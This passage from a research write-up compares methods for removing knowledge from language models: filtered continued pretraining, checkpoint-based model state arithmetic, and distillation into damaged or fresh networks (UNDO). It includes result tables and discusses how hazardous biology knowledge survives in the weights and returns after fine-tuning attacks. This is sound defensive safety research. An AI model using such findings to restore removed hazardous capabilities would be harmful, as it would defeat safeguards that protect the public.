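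| Model | ROUGE, forgotten authors | Answers that match the truth, forgotten authors | Score on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| After TOFU | 0.94 | 95% | 98% |
| After TOFU, then C4 | 0.49 | 52% | 66% |
| Reference model after C4 | 0.38 | 17% | About 69% |

GPT-4o judged the answers for the last two columns by picking the candidate closest in meaning to the model's answer. The model still gave the true answer to about half of the questions, so it had moved only a little over halfway to the reference. Measured by word overlap, it seems to have moved 80% of the way.

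Even a short training run on unfamiliar text thus caused a lot of forgetting. The model also lost about a third of its score on the retained authors, because nothing in C4 distinguished them from the authors it was meant to forget. Training on a filtered corpus would reduce that score less, since the corpus still contains most of what the model should keep. The knowledge being tested was also injected after pretraining, and injected knowledge seems to fade faster than pretrained knowledge.

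So the baseline's results don't establish what continued pretraining on filtered text would do. Long training on new text at a high learning rate would probably erase many rare facts that the baseline leaves in place. It would probably preserve much of the model's knowledge of a common topic, but the evidence for that comes from these longer runs rather than from TOFU.

### The missing Deep Ignorance model

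One experiment would test this almost directly. EleutherAI has released the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model as it was after 500 billion tokens, before annealing. The annealing data and the filtering code are public too. Someone could filter the annealing data and train the unfiltered model on it. EleutherAI's list of 18 released models doesn't include this combination, but it does include the models on either side of it:

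| Pretraining text | Annealing text | Robust score, before and after annealing | Cloze score, before and after annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 38.25% → 42.97% | 36.06% → 36.34% |
| Unfiltered | Filtered | 38.25% → ? | 36.06% → ? |
| Filtered with classifier | Filtered with blocklist alone | 33.53% → 36.75% | 24.72% → 25.19% |
| Filtered with classifier | Filtered with classifier | 33.53% → 35.25% | 24.72% → 25.74% |
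| Filtered with blocklist alone | Filtered with blocklist alone | 33.29% → 35.37% | 25.65% → 24.44% |
| Filtered with blocklist alone | Filtered with classifier | 33.29% → 33.99% | 25.65% → 26.77% |

Filtered annealing raised the robust score of all four filtered models by 1 to 3 points. The scientific papers and instructions in the annealing text probably made the models better at multiple-choice tests like this one. A rise of that size in the missing model would therefore not mean that it had learned more hazardous biology, and could hide a small loss of that knowledge.

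The cloze score would be a better guide because it changed by no more than about a point during annealing, filtered or not, yet differed widely between the unfiltered model (36%) and the filtered ones (around 25%). The unfiltered model had already reached 36% before annealing began, so a lower score after filtered annealing would point to forgetting. The missing model, pretrained on unfiltered text and annealed on filtered text, should stay near 36% if filtered annealing erases nothing and fall to about 25% if it works as well as filtering from the start. The forgetting studies make a score between the two likely, probably nearer to 36%.

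The run would take about a tenth of the compute used to train a Deep Ignorance model. Intermediate checkpoints would show whether the cloze score was still falling at the end, which would be a better guide to the effect of a longer continuation than the final score alone.

### Equal scores from different starting weights

Even if the missing model reached 25%, it might still differ from a model that never learned the topic, because a low score doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data mainly to make it hard to restore, since anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

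In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues tested a case where the scores match by design. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English half alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two gave almost the same outputs. When they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the originally bilingual model learned Korean much faster. A third model, which copied the same predictions but started from random weights, learned it about as slowly as the English-only model.

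The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the skills to forget. The old weights evidently still held something useful that didn't show in the outputs. Continuing pretraining on filtered text provides a much weaker signal than this copying, because it doesn't train the model how to behave on the forgotten topic. It is therefore unlikely to remove the hidden knowledge more thoroughly.

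A developer who wants lasting removal therefore has reason to change the starting weights as well as the later training data.

### Using a checkpoint from before the target data

The most direct option is to go back to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the unwanted data, and train from there on the retained data. A method called Rewind-to-Delete does this and has a mathematical guarantee. But *Revisiting the Past* points out that it needs more computation as the amount of retained data grows, because the model has to relearn everything after the checkpoint.

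*Revisiting the Past* proposes a cheaper use of old checkpoints, called model state arithmetic or MSA. It fine-tunes the old checkpoint on the forget set and records how far each weight moves. This estimates what the forget set did to the model. MSA then subtracts a multiple of that change from the final model, and can add a similar change from a sample of the retained data:

new weights = final weights − α · (change from forget set) + β · (change from retained sample)

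The sample is usually no larger than the forget set, so the compute required depends on the size of the forget set rather than the size of the rest of the corpus. The developer also needs to have kept the checkpoint and to try several values of α and β.

The main test used OLMo-2-7B, which had trained on about 4 trillion tokens before it learned the TOFU authors. The task was to forget 10% of the authors. These are some of the results, again with GPT-4o as judge:

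| Method | Forgotten authors: true answer gone | Forgotten authors: same answer as the retrained model | Score on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| MSA, checkpoint at 500 billion tokens | 78% | 31% | 64% |
| MSA, checkpoint at 2.2 trillion | 76% | 40% | 85% |
| MSA, checkpoint at 3.9 trillion | 82% | 45% | 83% |
| MSA, checkpoint just before TOFU | 84% | 42% | 82% |
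| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |

RMU removed more of the true answers and did less damage, but its answers rarely resembled the retrained model's. MSA came closest to the retrained model, though it still matched fewer than half of its answers. A checkpoint from more than 100 billion tokens earlier did as well as the last one, but the oldest checkpoint did clearly worse, mainly on the retained authors.

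It matters much more that the checkpoint comes before the target data. In the experiment with C4, MSA reached a forget quality of 0.42 or 0.70 with checkpoints from before TOFU, but only about 10⁻⁹ with the checkpoint from after TOFU and before C4. When the model learned TOFU's fictitious authors twice, with C4 in between, again only checkpoints from before the first round worked well.

This is a serious limit for hazardous biology, because the topic is spread through the whole web corpus. A model begins training on it almost immediately, so a checkpoint from before the first exposure would be close to random weights, and going back that far amounts to filtering from the start. MSA suits data that arrives late and all together, such as a licensed archive added near the end of training.

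### Distilling into a damaged or fresh network

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues first apply an ordinary unlearning method, which stops the model from showing the unwanted ability but leaves it easy to restore. They then distil this model into a student that starts with random weights, so it has no old weights in which the hidden ability could survive. In their language and arithmetic tests, the students resisted relearning far better than the teachers, and some came close to models trained on filtered data.

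A fresh student needs a lot of training, so they also tried damaging the old network instead of replacing it. They call this version UNDO. The student's starting weights are

(1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

The student is the unlearned model when α is 0 and an entirely new network when α and β are both 1. Distillation then repairs the damage, and stops once the student recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained ability or has gone through the pretraining data once.

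More damage slowed relearning but made the repair take longer. An α of 0.2 was enough to help noticeably in the language test, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest settings, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute.

How well students resist relearning depends on their teacher. In arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU got only 62% of additions and subtractions right and still solved 6.8% of the problems it should have forgotten. With another unlearning method, the figures were 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's students resisted relearning less well than the other teacher's students, but better than the RMU teacher itself.

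Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on WMDP, with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. Before distillation, they shrank every weight by a quarter and added no noise. The model then relearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity more slowly than after unlearning alone, across seven kinds of fine-tuning attack. But its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since the distillation text was only 0.015% the size of the original pretraining corpus.

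Distillation saves more on labelling than on compute. UNDO needed labels for about 0.01% of the pretraining data, enough to run the first unlearning step, whereas filtered continuation and filtering from the start both need a filter that works on every document. Distillation takes several times as much compute as a filtered continuation like the one in Deep Ignorance, and a developer who can already filter the whole corpus would save only 20% to 40% of the compute by choosing UNDO over retraining.
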